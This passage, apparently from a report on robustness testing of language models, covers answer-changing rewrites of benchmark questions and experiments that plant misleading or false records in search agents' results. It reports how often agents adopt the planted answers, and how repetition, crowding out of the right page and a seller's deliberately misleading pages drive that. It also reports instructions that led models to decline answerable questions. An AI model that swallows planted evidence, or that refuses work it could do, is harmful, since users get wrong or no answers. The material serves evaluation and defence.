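The edited items might have been harder or less clear than the originals. To check, team members who hadn't written the edits answered at least 100 original items and one edited version of each, in each of four datasets, two of which are in the table. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the system lost 15.1. On ROPES, people lost 3.0 and the system lost 15.2. Difficulty or unclear wording could therefore account for almost half of the system's loss on Quoref and about a fifth on ROPES, though both figures are rough because the samples were small.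 The team didn't run this check on DROP, which had the largest loss.

### Simple and hard edits to mathematics problems

Huang and colleagues started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from American high school competitions. Twelve doctoral students made two rewrites of each problem, both of which change the answer with as small an edit as possible. The original method still works on the simple rewrite but fails on the hard one, which needs more advanced mathematics. A second student checked each rewrite, and the team rechecked every problem on which o1-mini's answer differed from the recorded one.

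| Model | Originals | Simple rewrites | Hard rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The simple rewrites made little difference to the best models, but they exposed memorisation in some weaker ones. MATH has a training part, which developers may use to train models, and a test part. MetaMath-13B, a small model built for mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original training problems and 5.2% of the original test problems. When the simple rewrites changed the numbers, it solved 7.3% of the training problems and 7.8% of the test problems, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared.

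All 18 models did worse on the hard rewrites. To find out why, Huang and colleagues read 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all on problems where the model had failed the hard rewrite but solved the original or the simple rewrite. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods or assumptions. With only 20 errors per model, the 95% intervals are wide (about 22–61% and 11–47%). The attribution is also partly subjective, since someone has to decide from the written working whether the model was following the old problem.

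In one original question, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard rewrite, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The person in the middle now has to speak second, so the answer drops to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reasoned that the new condition only meant three people in a row, and answered 1/12.

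Memorisation can also produce wrong answers that differ from the old answer. Another original question asks for all the integers that satisfy an equation, and the only one is 5. The rewrite changes the equation and asks for the smallest solution, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation but gave both 10 and 13, as if the question still asked for all the solutions.

### Harder or misleading?

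A serious objection to reading these results as evidence of brittleness is that the hard rewrites need more advanced mathematics, so a model might fail them even if it had never seen the originals. The same objection applies to the fall in scores that Li and colleagues report in *RIDE*, where the rewrites are harder by design.

The method that Li and colleagues use to measure difficulty can also show how much it might explain. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, gives the probability of a correct answer as

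1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)),

where θ is the test taker's ability and d is the question's difficulty. If we treat all the problems in each set as equally difficult, GPT-4o's fall from 67.0% to 39.4% corresponds to an increase in d of 1.14. The same increase would bring o1-preview to 70%, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to 80% and o1-mini to 84%. Their real scores were 72%, 78% and 78%. A single increase in difficulty therefore fits the scores fairly well, and with 279 problems, even o1-mini's shortfall of about 6 points could be partly chance. This doesn't prove that difficulty was the cause, because models that were all misled to a similar degree would produce the same pattern. But the scores alone can't decide between the two explanations.

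One way to rule out greater difficulty as the cause of a score drop is to use rewrites that are as hard as the originals. The simple rewrites come close to this, and o1-mini's score didn't drop on them. Other tests have found failures even at matched difficulty. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) varied simple problems while keeping their structure and difficulty the same. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did clearly better than ordinary language models, but their scores still fluctuated strongly between versions, which greater difficulty can't explain.

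A rewrite that is as hard as the original question usually preserves its method, so it can't show whether a system has memorised that method. To address this, an evaluator could write new control problems that need the same method as the hard rewrites but don't resemble any well-known problem. If a system solved 90% of the controls and 78% of the rewrites, difficulty would be a poor explanation for the 12-point gap.

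The evaluator can also check how many of a system's wrong answers to q' repeat the old answer a. The difficulty of q' can explain an error, but not why the system gave a in particular. o1-mini gave the old answer in 9 of its 60 errors on the hard rewrites and in none of its 14 errors on the simple ones. Only three of the 18 models repeated the old answer in more than 10% of their errors on the hard rewrites. Some matches will be coincidences, because many of these problems have small whole numbers as answers. The evaluator can estimate how many by counting how often a system's wrong answers match the old answers to unrelated problems.

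A low repetition rate is weak evidence that the original questions did no harm. The rate misses cases like the one in which o1-mini gave 10 and 13. Only 15% of o1-mini's errors on the hard rewrites repeated the old answer, but Huang and colleagues attributed 40% of the o1-mini errors they read to memorisation.

### Rewrites that should be easier

Difficulty is less of a concern when the rewrites are easy for people. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, mostly at primary school level. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they meet. In the rewrite they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% on the originals and 29.9% on the rewrites, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5% and 22.7%.

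Two features of the test inflate these gaps. Yan and colleagues chose originals that leading models could solve, so the scores on the originals were bound to be high. Also, 32 of the rewrites have no solution, so they test whether a model will reject an unsolvable question. o1 got 13.75% of those right and DeepSeek-R1 got 3.1%. Leaving them out raises the two models' scores only to about 34% and 28%, so most of each gap remains.

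The models might also have treated the changed wording as a typing error and answered the familiar question. To test this, Yan and colleagues told them that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal meaning. On the rewritten problems, o1's score rose from 29.9% to 41.0% and DeepSeek-R1's from 22.7% to 26.3%, so assumed typing errors explain some of the failures but not most of them. The instruction also made some models too strict about the wording of ordinary problems. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals fell from 81.9% to 44.4%.

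*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 30 pairs of questions. Each original is a riddle from the internet, and each rewrite removes the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the rewrite he rides out on Monday, and the explanation is simply that Monday follows Sunday.

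Nine models answered every item ten times. One hundred adults each answered three riddles and three rewrites on paper. The rewrites were based on either the same riddles or other ones.

| | Original riddles | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
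| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

People scored much higher on the rewrites than on the riddles, while every model scored lower. This is the best reply to the objection that the rewrites are simply harder, because harder questions should have lowered the human scores too. Difficulty can also be defined for models separately, and Li and colleagues define it by how often models fail. Under that definition, any rewrite that models fail counts as hard, so difficulty is no longer an alternative explanation to brittleness.

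Human and model scores are less comparable on the original riddles. Fascendini and colleagues left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, but the models' training data probably included many of the riddles. To test this, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly.

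Models that had memorized a riddle were more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the rewrite. An increase of one standard deviation in how closely a model reproduced a riddle multiplied its odds of solving the original by 1.43 and its odds of solving the rewrite by 0.76. The latter would lower a 50% chance of solving a rewrite to about 43%. Memorization doesn't fully determine the result, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized the same number of riddles, but their scores on the rewrites were 51 points apart.

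Some items have a second valid answer. For example, the cowboy's horse could still be called Sunday when he leaves on Monday. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per item, but found that this marked some sound answers wrong, so for their main results they also accepted listed alternatives. The change raised the human score on the original riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%. The list is still incomplete. For a rewritten question about when Christmas ends, the only accepted answer is December 25, although January 5 is defensible for anyone who counts twelve days of Christmas. The contrast between people and models held under both scoring rules.

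### Extended reasoning and closed gaps

Fascendini and colleagues report that they ran every model without extended reasoning and asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation. Their results therefore can't show how well the same models would do with longer reasoning or responses.

Other tests give mixed evidence on whether reasoning helps. In Yan and colleagues' study, the 2025 reasoning models did no better on the rewrites than the best models without long reasoning. The more recent *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), which groups logic questions into 350 families of reworded versions, found a large benefit for one model. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got every version right in only 60.3% of families. With reasoning, it got every version right in 85.4% of families. The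 larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% with or without reasoning, but it reached 97.7% with reasoning when one category of questions was removed. Most of the rewordings preserve the answer and only some reverse it, so these figures mix oversensitivity with overstability.

On some tests, models now score nearly as well on rewritten questions as on the originals. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of school mathematics problems with changed names or numbers. The model lost at most 1.7 points under any of the three ways of prompting it. On Yadav and Bhardwaj's comments, a frontier language model scored 100% on both accuracy and consistency. On the rewritten riddles, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10 points, or about 7 after a statistical adjustment for differences between riddles, while the other eight models lost between 17 and 63.

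For strong models, the original questions may no longer be informative on their own. On Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a set of MATH problems, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 all scored between 96.0% and 96.4% in January 2026. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it because scores are so close to the maximum.

A high score on the rewrites doesn't prove understanding, because a contrast set covers only some of the questions similar to the original. Adding another rewrite to a set can lower consistency but never raise it. Once the rewrites are public, they can also enter training data, as the originals did.

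A model that passes a test with one kind of rewrite may still do poorly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.7 points when Kutakh changed the names and numbers in school problems, but 17 points when Fascendini and colleagues removed the trick from riddles.

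## Planting the rewritten question's answer in what a search agent reads

An evaluator can also use a rewrite to plant evidence. The evaluator still asks q, but puts b, the answer to q', in what a search agent reads. Researchers first tried a version of this on reading systems, which answer from a single passage.

### One added sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used 1,000 questions from SQuAD, a benchmark in which every answer is a stretch of text in a Wikipedia paragraph. They built one distracting sentence for each paragraph in four steps and added it to the end.

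1. A program alters the question by swapping in antonyms and similar names or numbers. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about an NBC division and foreign television.
2. The program picks a fake answer of roughly the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
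4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other crowdworkers discard any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

The correct answer stays the same because the new sentence is about a different company and a different market. Even so, the average F1 of sixteen systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when each system got whichever approved sentence hurt it most, and to 46.6 when the sentence was chosen at random. People lost only 3.4 points with a random sentence, so the passages were still clear. In the four systems that Jia and Liang examined, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence.

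Training on altered passages raised one system's F1 on similar passages from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the planted sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the list of fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few stock answers. Tests like this should therefore vary where the planted material appears and what it looks like.

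These sentences were made up, since Central Park has no NBC division, and the systems had nothing else to read. A search agent can look further, and an evaluator can plant true evidence for it to read.

### Ten records among the search results

Zhang and colleagues did this with 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: GAIA, HLE, BrowseComp-Plus and the DeepSearch part of xbench, another test for search agents. For each question, they wrote ten records for a rewrite that had passed their model's checks. Each record looks like a search result and opens as a web page. One record uses q' and nine use paraphrases of it, but all ten give b as the answer. The snippet in the search results contains b, and the full page repeats it several times. A record for the Sosa question has to mention the range 2001–2009, because without it the answer 2 would not be true.

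When the agent searches, four things happen.

1. The search tool fetches the ordinary results, ten from Google or, for BrowseComp-Plus, some from the benchmark's own document collection.
2. It adds the ten planted records to them.
3. An embedding model, which represents texts as vectors, scores how similar each candidate is to the agent's query.
4. The agent receives the ten highest-scoring results and can open any of them.

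In a clean run, the agent gets only the ordinary search results. Zhang and colleagues never put the records on the public web, where they could have affected other people's tests. They ran each question three times without the records and three times with them, using the same tools and instructions for Tongyi DeepResearch, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. None of these was among the strongest models available when the study appeared in August 2026, so leading agents may behave differently.

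### Counting adoption

Write M(q; C) for the agent's answer to q when it searches the ordinary collection C, and D for the planted records. The study's three main measures are

clean accuracy = Pr[M(q; C) = a],

augmented accuracy = Pr[M(q; C ∪ D) = a],

RAA = Pr[M(q; C ∪ D) = b].

Here RAA is the rewrite-answer adoption rate.

Zhang and colleagues also split RAA by whether the agent was right in the clean run. RAA-C is the adoption rate when it was right, and RAA-F the rate when it was wrong. The overall rate is the weighted average of the two:

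RAA = clean accuracy × RAA-C + (1 − clean accuracy) × RAA-F.

For Tongyi on xbench, clean accuracy was 69.3%, RAA-C was 20.7% and RAA-F was 41.3%. This gives 0.693 × 20.7 + 0.307 × 41.3 = 14.3 + 12.7 = 27.0, which matches the reported rate. Switching to b can't lower accuracy on questions the agent already got wrong, so only the 14.3 points from questions it had answered correctly could have lowered Tongyi's score.

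GPT-5.4 judged the answers that simple text matching couldn't settle, using only the final answer. An answer that offered both a and b without choosing didn't count as adoption. The authors checked 48 decisions, two adoptions and two other answers from each combination of agent and benchmark, and agreed with all of them. With 24 cases of each kind, though, up to about 14% of either label could still be wrong.

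### What the records did to three agents

The table gives percentages, with 95% intervals that come from resampling the questions.

| Agent | Benchmark | Clean accuracy | Augmented accuracy | Change in points (95% interval) | RAA | RAA-C / RAA-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi | xbench | 69.3 | 52.0 | −17.3 (−24.0 to −10.7) | 27.0 | 20.7 / 41.3 |
| Tongyi | GAIA | 66.0 | 57.3 | −8.7 (−16.3 to −1.0) | 17.7 | 14.1 / 24.5 |
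| Tongyi | BrowseComp-Plus | 27.0 | 19.3 | −7.7 (−14.7 to −0.7) | 36.3 | 28.4 / 39.3 |
| Tongyi | HLE | 28.7 | 26.7 | −2.0 (−9.0 to +5.0) | 17.7 | 25.6 / 14.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | xbench | 65.0 | 52.7 | −12.3 (−19.0 to −5.7) | 23.0 | 19.0 / 30.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | GAIA | 59.0 | 53.3 | −5.7 (−14.0 to +2.7) | 22.0 | 14.7 / 32.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | BrowseComp-Plus | 31.7 | 22.0 | −9.7 (−18.0 to −1.7) | 29.0 | 33.7 / 26.8 |
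| GPT-5 mini | HLE | 30.7 | 24.3 | −6.3 (−11.7 to −1.3) | 15.0 | 13.0 / 15.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | xbench | 74.3 | 71.0 | −3.3 (−9.0 to +2.0) | 7.7 | 6.7 / 10.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GAIA | 62.3 | 57.0 | −5.3 (−11.7 to +1.0) | 10.7 | 9.6 / 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | BrowseComp-Plus | 43.0 | 52.3 | +9.3 (+1.7 to +17.0) | 5.0 | 6.2 / 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | HLE | 46.7 | 44.7 | −2.0 (−8.0 to +4.3) | 13.7 | 10.0 / 16.9 |

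Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. Seven of the twelve intervals exclude zero, six showing a drop and one a gain. If the records had no effect, we would expect fewer than one of the twelve to exclude zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. The drop varied widely between agents. Tongyi lost 8.9 points on average and GPT-5 mini lost 8.5, but Gemini lost only 0.3 because its gain on BrowseComp-Plus nearly cancelled its losses elsewhere.

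Clean accuracy didn't predict these differences, as the xbench rows for Tongyi and Gemini show. Zhang and colleagues examined one augmented run per xbench question for each agent. Planted snippets containing b appeared in all 100 runs for each agent, but Tongyi opened at least one planted page in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2. The runs can't show whether Gemini detected the mismatch or chose other pages for some other reason.

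Adoption rates were higher in nine of the twelve rows when the agent had been wrong in the clean run. An agent with no good answer of its own may be more likely to accept one from the search results. Some of the rates are imprecise. For example, Tongyi's 36.3% on BrowseComp-Plus has a standard deviation of 24 points across three runs.

### Adoption, redirection and help

The biographical clues in one question point to Casey Means, but the planted records name her brother, Calley Means. Tongyi did the hard part by identifying Casey Means from the clues, but then answered "Calley Means", which was not what the question asked for.

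Planted records can also cause an error when the agent doesn't adopt the planted answer. Another question asks for a chemical's identification number in the PubChem database, and the planted records give the chemical's molecular weight, 325.8. Tongyi identified 325.8 as a likely weight, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned that compound's number, 160966, instead of the correct number, 4192. This kind of error counts toward the drop in accuracy but not toward RAA.

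In a third case the records helped. The question was about the protagonist of a game that a certain company had adapted for an early console, and the planted answer was the game's title, *Venture*. In the clean run Gemini picked the wrong protagonist, Bounty Bob. With the records it looked up the hero of *Venture* and correctly answered "Winky".

The last case suggests a reason for Gemini's gain on BrowseComp-Plus. The benchmark's questions take many steps, and when a rewrite asks for an intermediate result on the way to a, planting its answer gives the agent one of those steps. An evaluator who wants to measure only the harm from misapplied evidence could leave out such rewrites or report them separately. Rewrites that shift a date range mostly avoid the problem, though their planted records can still help, as happened when Tongyi answered the Sosa question.

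### Timing, format and repetition

Zhang and colleagues varied three features of the planted evidence, all with Tongyi. Placing a record at the top of an early, middle or late page of search results gave adoption rates of 9%, 10% and 15%. The gap between early and late is only 6 questions in 100, which could be chance. If it is real, late placement may work better because the agent is about to answer.

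On 100 GAIA questions, the search agent adopted the planted answer 23% of the time when the records had an explicit answer field and 19% of the time when they were in ordinary prose. The question-and-answer layout is therefore not the main cause of adoption. More surprisingly, accuracy barely changed. It was 60% in the clean runs, 59% with answer fields and 60% with prose.

A rough reconstruction from the reported rates suggests that, with answer fields, Tongyi switched to b on 10 of the 60 questions it had answered correctly. Accuracy fell by only one question, so at least 9 questions must have gone from wrong to right. Some of those gains may have come from useful clues in the records and others from ordinary variation between runs. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the records had almost no effect, even though the agent gave the planted answer to 23 questions.

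The third comparison used a separate sample of about 100 questions and always planted ten records. In one condition, all ten came from a single rewrite and gave the same answer, b. In the other, they came from several rewrites of the same original question and gave different answers.

| Planted records | Clean accuracy (implied) | Augmented accuracy | RAA | RAA-C / RAA-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from one rewrite | 72.7% | 49.5% | 20.2% | 19.4% / 22.2% |
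| Ten from several rewrites | 72.0% | 73.0% | 15.0% | 9.7% / 28.6% |

Zhang and colleagues don't give clean accuracy for this sample, but it can be calculated from the adoption rates. For example, 14 adoptions among 72 correct clean runs and 6 among 27 wrong ones produce exactly the rates in the first row. By this calculation, records from one rewrite lowered Tongyi's accuracy by about 23 points, while records from several rewrites didn't lower it. The sample was unusually easy for Tongyi, whose clean accuracy averaged 48% over the four benchmarks in the main test, so the size of the effect may differ on other questions.

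One plausible explanation is that ten pages with the same answer look to the agent like agreement among sources, while pages with different answers make it check what each page is about. If so, the main results depend heavily on repetition. A real search would rarely return ten copies of one neighbouring fact.

### Crowding out the right page

Repetition could also work by pushing out the pages the agent needs, since the tool returns ten results and the ten planted records are written to resemble the agent's query. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the ten results were planted records.

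In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) studied this effect with false claims. They planted one, three or eight paraphrases of a claim in a collection of Wikipedia passages and left the passage with the correct answer in place. The agents, built on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, saw three passages per search and could search up to four times. They switched to the planted answer on 29–48% of the questions they had answered correctly without the claims when one paraphrase was planted, and on 58–66% when eight were.

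Most of the extra damage came from the agents not finding the right passage. The copies filled the top results, and the agents stopped searching sooner. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models, retrieved the right passage in 52.6% of runs with one copy and 20.1% with eight. When it retrieved that passage, it gave the planted answer 39.2% of the time with one copy and 30.8% with eight, so more copies didn't make the claim more convincing.

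It is unclear how much this affected Zhang and colleagues' agents. Ten results leave more room than three, and the agents could make many more searches. The comparison with several rewrites also used ten records, and accuracy held up, which is some evidence against crowding out as the main cause. But records about several different questions may have matched the agent's queries less well and so taken fewer places in the results.

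Three changes to the test would help to separate the explanations:

- Plant a single record as well as ten. The timing comparison came close to this, and adoption was still 9–15%.
- Add a control run with ten accurate pages on the same topic that answer neither q nor q'. If accuracy falls as much as it does with the planted records, crowding out is the likely cause.
- Record whether the agent had a page supporting a in its results, and report adoption separately for runs with and without one.

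The control run should order its results with the same embedding model as the augmented run. In the web tests, only the clean runs kept Google's order, so the two kinds of run differed in the order of results as well as in the planted records.

### Would the agent have answered b anyway?

RAA counts every augmented run that ends in b after a planted record has appeared, even if the agent would have reached b without the record. This can happen because a good rewrite makes b an answer that a small mistake can produce. For example, an agent that misreads the start year in the Sosa question can get 2 from an ordinary discography.

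Scoring the clean runs against b as well would fix this. If β is the share of clean runs that answer b, the records account for about RAA − β. For example, if Tongyi had answered b in 5% of its clean xbench runs, the records would account for about 22 of the 27 points. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge a separate label for answers that matched b when no planted record had appeared, but they don't report how often the judge used it. Their claim that the records induced adoption in all twelve rows therefore lacks a direct baseline.

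This baseline can be large. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari et al., 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in English and Farsi, with and without a true but misleading hint. One question asks which country the first wife of the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh came from. She was Swiss, but the hint describes his later marriage to a German student. In English, the models chose the option that the hint favoured 23% of the time without the hints and about two-thirds of the time with them, so the hints account for roughly 44 points. The hints also lowered accuracy from 48% to 23%.

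Those rates don't transfer to search agents. The models had only four options and couldn't look anything up, and the prompt presented the hint as "a piece of information". An agent in an open-ended test is less likely to answer b by chance. But the hinted option's baseline was 23%, compared with about 14 or 15% for each of the other two wrong options, because the hints pointed to tempting mistakes. The answer to an answer-changing rewrite is also likely to be a tempting mistake on the original question.

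RAA-C is less exposed to this problem, because the agent answered a in the matching clean run. But one correct run may have been lucky. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), another multiple-choice test of true but misleading evidence, measured how much this matters. Among questions that a model had answered correctly once without any evidence, the misleading evidence changed 27.7% of its answers to the planted one. The figure was 18.4% when the test included only questions that the model got right under three different orders of the options. An evaluator with three clean runs per question can apply a similar filter to a search agent by requiring all three to be correct.

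### True evidence compared with false

In Zhang and colleagues' audit, people couldn't confirm b as the answer to q' for 6 of 40 rewrites, so some of the planted pages may have been false. Those pages probably don't explain the results. Even a false page about 2001–2009 doesn't cover 2000–2009, so the agent still has to misapply it to reach b. But if 15% of the records were false and the agent adopted b every time it saw them, they could account for 15 of Tongyi's 27 points on xbench. Reporting RAA separately for the rewrites that people have confirmed would show whether false pages explain the results.

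GPT-5.4's triple role as writer, verifier and judge matters less here, because the annotators found b wrong for q in all 40 rewrites.

In a direct comparison, false evidence does more damage than true but misleading evidence. Wang and colleagues built *MisleadQA* to compare them. Each of its 959 questions comes with three short statements: the correct fact; a true fact about another year, place or entity; and a false statement that gives the second fact's value as the answer. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the true but misleading statement would give the wage for 2016, and the false one would give the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015.

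The table shows how often six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters chose the planted answer. It covers only questions that the models had answered correctly when given no statement.

| Statements in the prompt | Planted answer chosen |
|---|---|
| True but about something else | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| True but about something else, with the correct fact | 0.9% |
| False, with the correct fact | 21.0% |

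The third row suggests that true but misplaced evidence does little harm when the correct fact is also present, so it is more important to know whether Zhang and colleagues' agents had found that fact. But the conditions were favourable, because each statement was a single claim that named its year or place, which a web page may leave the reader to work out. One model, OLMo-2-13B, also raised the 29.3% average considerably by choosing the planted answer 72.8% of the time. The other five averaged 20.6%.

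Recognising a mismatch doesn't always prevent the error. In a separate request, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether each statement applied to the question, and the models correctly rejected the true but misleading statements only 62% of the time. On questions where they rejected the statement, they still chose the answer it supported 20% of the time when they saw the statement alone. OLMo again accounts for much of this, choosing the supported answer in 62% of such cases, compared with 7–19% for the other models.

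Adding one false document to what a search agent reads can greatly reduce its accuracy. *DRNoise* (2026) has 100 tasks in which the agent must combine several business records to find the answer, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered every March shipment on time. Adding one short report with a wrong answer cut the accuracy of four capable models by 66 to 88 percentage points. The models gave the planted answer on 73–98% of the tasks they had solved without the report. The test is also harder than Zhang and colleagues' in one respect, because no accurate document states the answer. When GPT-5.4 also received an accurate report that did, the rate at which it gave the planted answer fell from 84% to 36%. The large difference between the two studies' results therefore can't be due only to the planted report being false.

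*DRNoise* also supports the finding that clean accuracy is a poor guide to how often a model adopts the planted answer. Without the false report, MiMo v2.5 solved 82.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 81.7%. With it, MiMo v2.5 adopted the report's answer on 96.3% of those tasks and GPT-5.4 did so on 80.4%.

### Telling the agent to check

As a simple defence, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the original question fixed, identify what each piece of evidence supports, and use an answer from a related question only if it also satisfied the original. On 100 xbench questions with three runs each, RAA fell by 6.4 points (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0), from 20.7% to 14.3%. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 64.0% to 64.3%.

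The instruction made GPT-5 mini less likely to accept the planted answer but did little to help it find the right one. With the records present, accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%. The share of answers that were neither a nor b rose from 27.3% to 32.0%, which accounts for 4.7 points of the 6.4-point drop in adoption.

A stricter instruction in *MisleadQA* had a similar limit. Wang and colleagues told the models to answer only from evidence that applied to the question and otherwise to choose "Insufficient information". When the models saw only the true but misleading statement, the instruction reduced planted answers from 29.3% to 15.1%. But correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models declined to answer 77.9% of the time, as the instruction required. When they saw only the correct fact, declining was a mistake, and the instruction lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%.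 An evaluator testing a defence should therefore count correct answers, planted answers, other errors and refusals separately.

An instruction also helps more when it describes the misleading document more closely. In *DRNoise*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false report from 12% to 28%. Instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 64% and 67%, but their writers knew that the false document was a summary. Zhang and colleagues' instruction likewise warned the agent about evidence for related questions. A user who doesn't know what kind of misleading page to expect can't give such a specific warning.

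### How often agents meet such evidence

Zhang and colleagues' rates apply to agents that receive the planted records, which the search tool included as candidates for every query. On the real web, a search engine would first have to index the pages and rank them highly, which it might not do for an unknown site. The study therefore measures how agents use this evidence once they have it, but not how often users would get a wrong answer as a result.

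Someone could try to cause that deliberately. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a seller who publishes accurate pages that closely match what shoppers ask for, but whose product fails one of their requirements. A filter for false claims would not remove these pages.

Agents also make this mistake without a planted answer. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, found that agents sometimes used current web data when the task specified an earlier cutoff date. Those figures could be accurate on the day of the search but wrong for the period in question. In runs with nothing planted, an evaluator can check whether any page the agent read supports b and whether the agent then answered b.

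## Reporting robustness beside clean accuracy

A report should list each system's clean accuracy and robustness scores separately rather than average them, because two systems with the same average can differ in ways that matter to someone choosing between them. It should also include enough detail about the test for readers to judge how reliable the scores are.

### Two invented systems

The search agents Aster and Birch, and all the numbers about them, are invented. The evaluator has 400 original questions, each with one answer-changing rewrite, one paraphrase and ten planted pages. Each agent answers three times in every condition. Auditors checked 100 randomly chosen rewrites and passed 97, which puts the validity rate between about 92% and 99%.

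| Measure | Aster | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84% | 72% |
| Accuracy on paraphrases | 82% | 71% |
| Accuracy on rewrites | 60% | 72% |
| Change from clean accuracy (95% interval) | −24 (−28 to −20) | 0 (−3 to +3) |
| Consistency (original and rewrite) | 54% | 66% |
| Repetition rate | 24% | 4% |
| Accuracy with nearby evidence | 66% | 70% |
| Change from clean accuracy (95% interval) | −18 (−22 to −14) | −2 (−5 to +1) |
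| RAA | 22% | 6% |
| Clean runs that answer b | 4% | 3% |

The average of clean accuracy and accuracy on rewrites is 72% for both agents. Birch gets fewer of the originals right, but when it gets one right, it also gets the rewrite right 92% of the time (66/72), compared with 64% for Aster (54/84). The average doesn't show this difference, which affects what each developer should work on. Birch's developer needs to help it find more answers, while Aster's needs to make it more sensitive to the details that distinguish one question from another.

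Which agent is better depends on what people ask it. If a share s of users' questions are like the rewrites and the rest are like the originals, Aster's expected accuracy is 84 − 24s and Birch's is 72, so Birch is better when s is above one half. The evaluator can estimate s by sorting a sample of real queries into these two types.

If a share e of questions come with evidence like the planted pages, expected accuracy is 84 − 18e for Aster and 72 − 2e for the other system, so Aster is more accurate when e is below 0.75. Ten matching pages in one search are probably rare, so Aster is the better choice for most users when the comparison is based on nearby evidence.

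Some errors also do more harm than others. A student who reads the cited page may notice that it covers the wrong year. A company that copies annual figures straight into its accounts probably won't notice, so it might prefer Birch even if Aster were right slightly more often.

That company should also look at the results by edit type. Here each type has 80 rewrites.

| Edit | Aster's accuracy | Birch's accuracy |
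|---|---|---|
| Date or date range | 42% | 73% |
| Qualifier | 48% | 70% |
| Relation | 64% | 72% |
| Comparison direction | 72% | 75% |
| Requested attribute | 74% | 70% |

Aster's problem is mostly with dates and qualifiers. The small differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance, so they are no reason to prefer either agent.

### When an unchanged total hides two changes

Overall scores can be just as misleading in real results. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, extended reasoning left GPT-5.4's overall consistency unchanged only because large gains and losses cancelled out. Consistency rose from 50% to 94% on questions with nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". With reasoning, the model wrongly replied "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions.

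The same study shows why a report should separate edits that change the answer from edits that keep it. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini had a consistency of 60.3%. When the edit reversed the answer, it got both the base question and the edited one right 94.6% of the time, but this fell to 72.4% when the edit turned "if P, then Q" into "if not Q, then not P", which means the same thing. Most of its failures were therefore oversensitivity, so the 60.3% shouldn't be read as a measure of overstability. A large gap between accuracy and consistency isn't inevitable, since o4-mini scored 98.6% on the base questions and 96.9% on whole families.

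### Testing a drop when there is one run

If the system answered each question once, McNemar's test can show whether the drop in accuracy from the original questions to their rewrites is larger than chance would explain. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use the test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to compare a model with a compressed version of itself, but the calculation is the same for comparing original questions with their rewrites.

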